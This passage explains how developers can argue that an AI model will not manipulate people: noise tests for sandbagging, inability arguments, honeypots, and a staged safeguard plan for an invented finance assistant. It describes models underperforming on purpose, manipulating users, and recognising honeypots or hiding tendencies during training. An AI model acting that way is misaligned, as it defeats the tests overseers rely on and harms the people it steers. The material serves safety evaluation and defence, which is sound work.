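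Testers must also bring out the model's full ability and rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One check is to add random noise to the model's parameters. The noise should gradually worsen the performance of a model that isn't sandbagging, but a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts whatever is holding its performance down.

A developer can also argue, less directly, that the model lacks some skill that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three such skills: awareness of its own situation, long-term planning, and an understanding of what other people think and want. They consider this argument weaker than direct tests, because the list may be incomplete and a model may make up for one weakness with another strength. The argument already looks doubtful for planning. They wrote in 2025 that leading models struggled with long-term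 plans, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since broken into AISI's hardest test network.

The inability argument no longer holds once a model starts to pass the tests or testers can no longer tell whether it is holding back. It already fails for short, low-stakes conversations, since the helper in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment steered most unprotected people. For long campaigns against a company's own staff, Dassanayake and colleagues said in 2025 that nobody had run the tests the argument would need.

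Their oversight argument is that safeguards around a capable model would stop an attempted manipulation before it did unacceptable harm.

The remaining argument is that the model could manipulate people but can be trusted not to. Testers can gather evidence for this with a honeypot, a staged situation that gives the model an opportunity and a motive to manipulate someone. They might invent an employee who has access to valuable files and is having a hard time at home, then see whether the model takes advantage of him. Training records can also show that manipulation became rarer as training continued.

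Dassanayake and colleagues think this kind of evidence is currently insufficient for highly capable models. A honeypot is no longer informative once a model can recognise it, and a model that knows it is in training may hide a tendency that training has not removed. Developers also need to renew the argument after each round of training, because the new version may behave differently. Honeypots will therefore be least reliable for the strongest models, where developers will depend most on trust.

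A model with no bad goals of its own can still be misused. If a fraudster asks for a touching letter from a grandson in trouble, the model may write it in good faith. A safety case for a public product therefore also has to show that the model refuses such requests when people disguise them, or that another safeguard protects the victim.

### A plan for one invented product

Suppose a company called Harbour runs an AI money assistant for two million people. The assistant answers questions about savings, remembers earlier conversations and prepares bank transfers for customers to approve. Harbour worries that a future version might steer customers towards bad investments, and that fraudsters using other models might persuade them to empty their accounts.

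Every quarter, Harbour pays 2,000 volunteers £20 each. Half talk to a stand-in built from its newest model, which tries to get them to send the £20 to an invented fund. The other half talk to a neutral chatbot. The score is the difference between the two groups in the share of people who send the money, currently 9 percentage points.

Harbour sets its danger threshold at 30 points. The fastest growth it considers plausible is 4 points a quarter, and it would need two quarters to introduce its strongest safeguards at all its partner banks. The timing condition therefore limits the alert threshold to at most 30 − 4 × (1 + 2) = 18 points.

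| Stage | Measures | Evidence that would relax them |
|---|---|---|
| Now | A short warning that AI can be told to persuade; disclosure of any commission; no stored notes on illness, grief or debt; a one-day delay on first payments above £500 to a new recipient; a second-opinion model, built and tested but switched off | For the delay, a year-long trial in which customers without it lose no more to fraud than customers with it |
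| Alert threshold (18 points) | Second-opinion model switched on for payments and investments; monthly tests, some by outsiders; no new voice or memory features | Two different tests in a row that put the score below 18, even at the top of the margin of error |
| Danger threshold (30 points) | No transfers to new recipients unless a bank employee or a contact chosen by the customer confirms them; no stronger model without an approved safety case | With all safeguards on, the strongest stand-in succeeds with at most 20 of 1,000 volunteers, and fraud losses do not rise for six months |

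Harbour's current measures are cheap, and it can withdraw them. Most also work when Harbour doesn't know which manipulation technique is being used, and the delay protects customers from fraudsters who use somebody else's model. Harbour keeps the second-opinion model switched off because it would put some people off good advice, a harm that is easier to justify once the risk has grown. Harbour also trains the assistant not to flatter customers, since a warning would probably not protect them from flattery.

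The middle row includes a margin of error so that Harbour doesn't relax the safeguards too soon. If 18% of the stand-in's group and 2% of the neutral group send the money, the score is 16, but the true figure could be as high as 18.5, so the safeguards stay on. With a score of 14, the true figure could be at most about 16.4, which is low enough to relax them if a different test confirms this.

A £20 test is weak evidence of whether a chatbot could talk someone out of their life savings, so Harbour does not rely on the score alone. It also moves up a stage if it confirms ten cases in a quarter in which a chatbot talked a customer out of more than £1,000, whatever the latest score. It then returns to the lower stage only when investigators have worked out how the chatbots succeeded and a stand-in using the same method fails against the safeguards.
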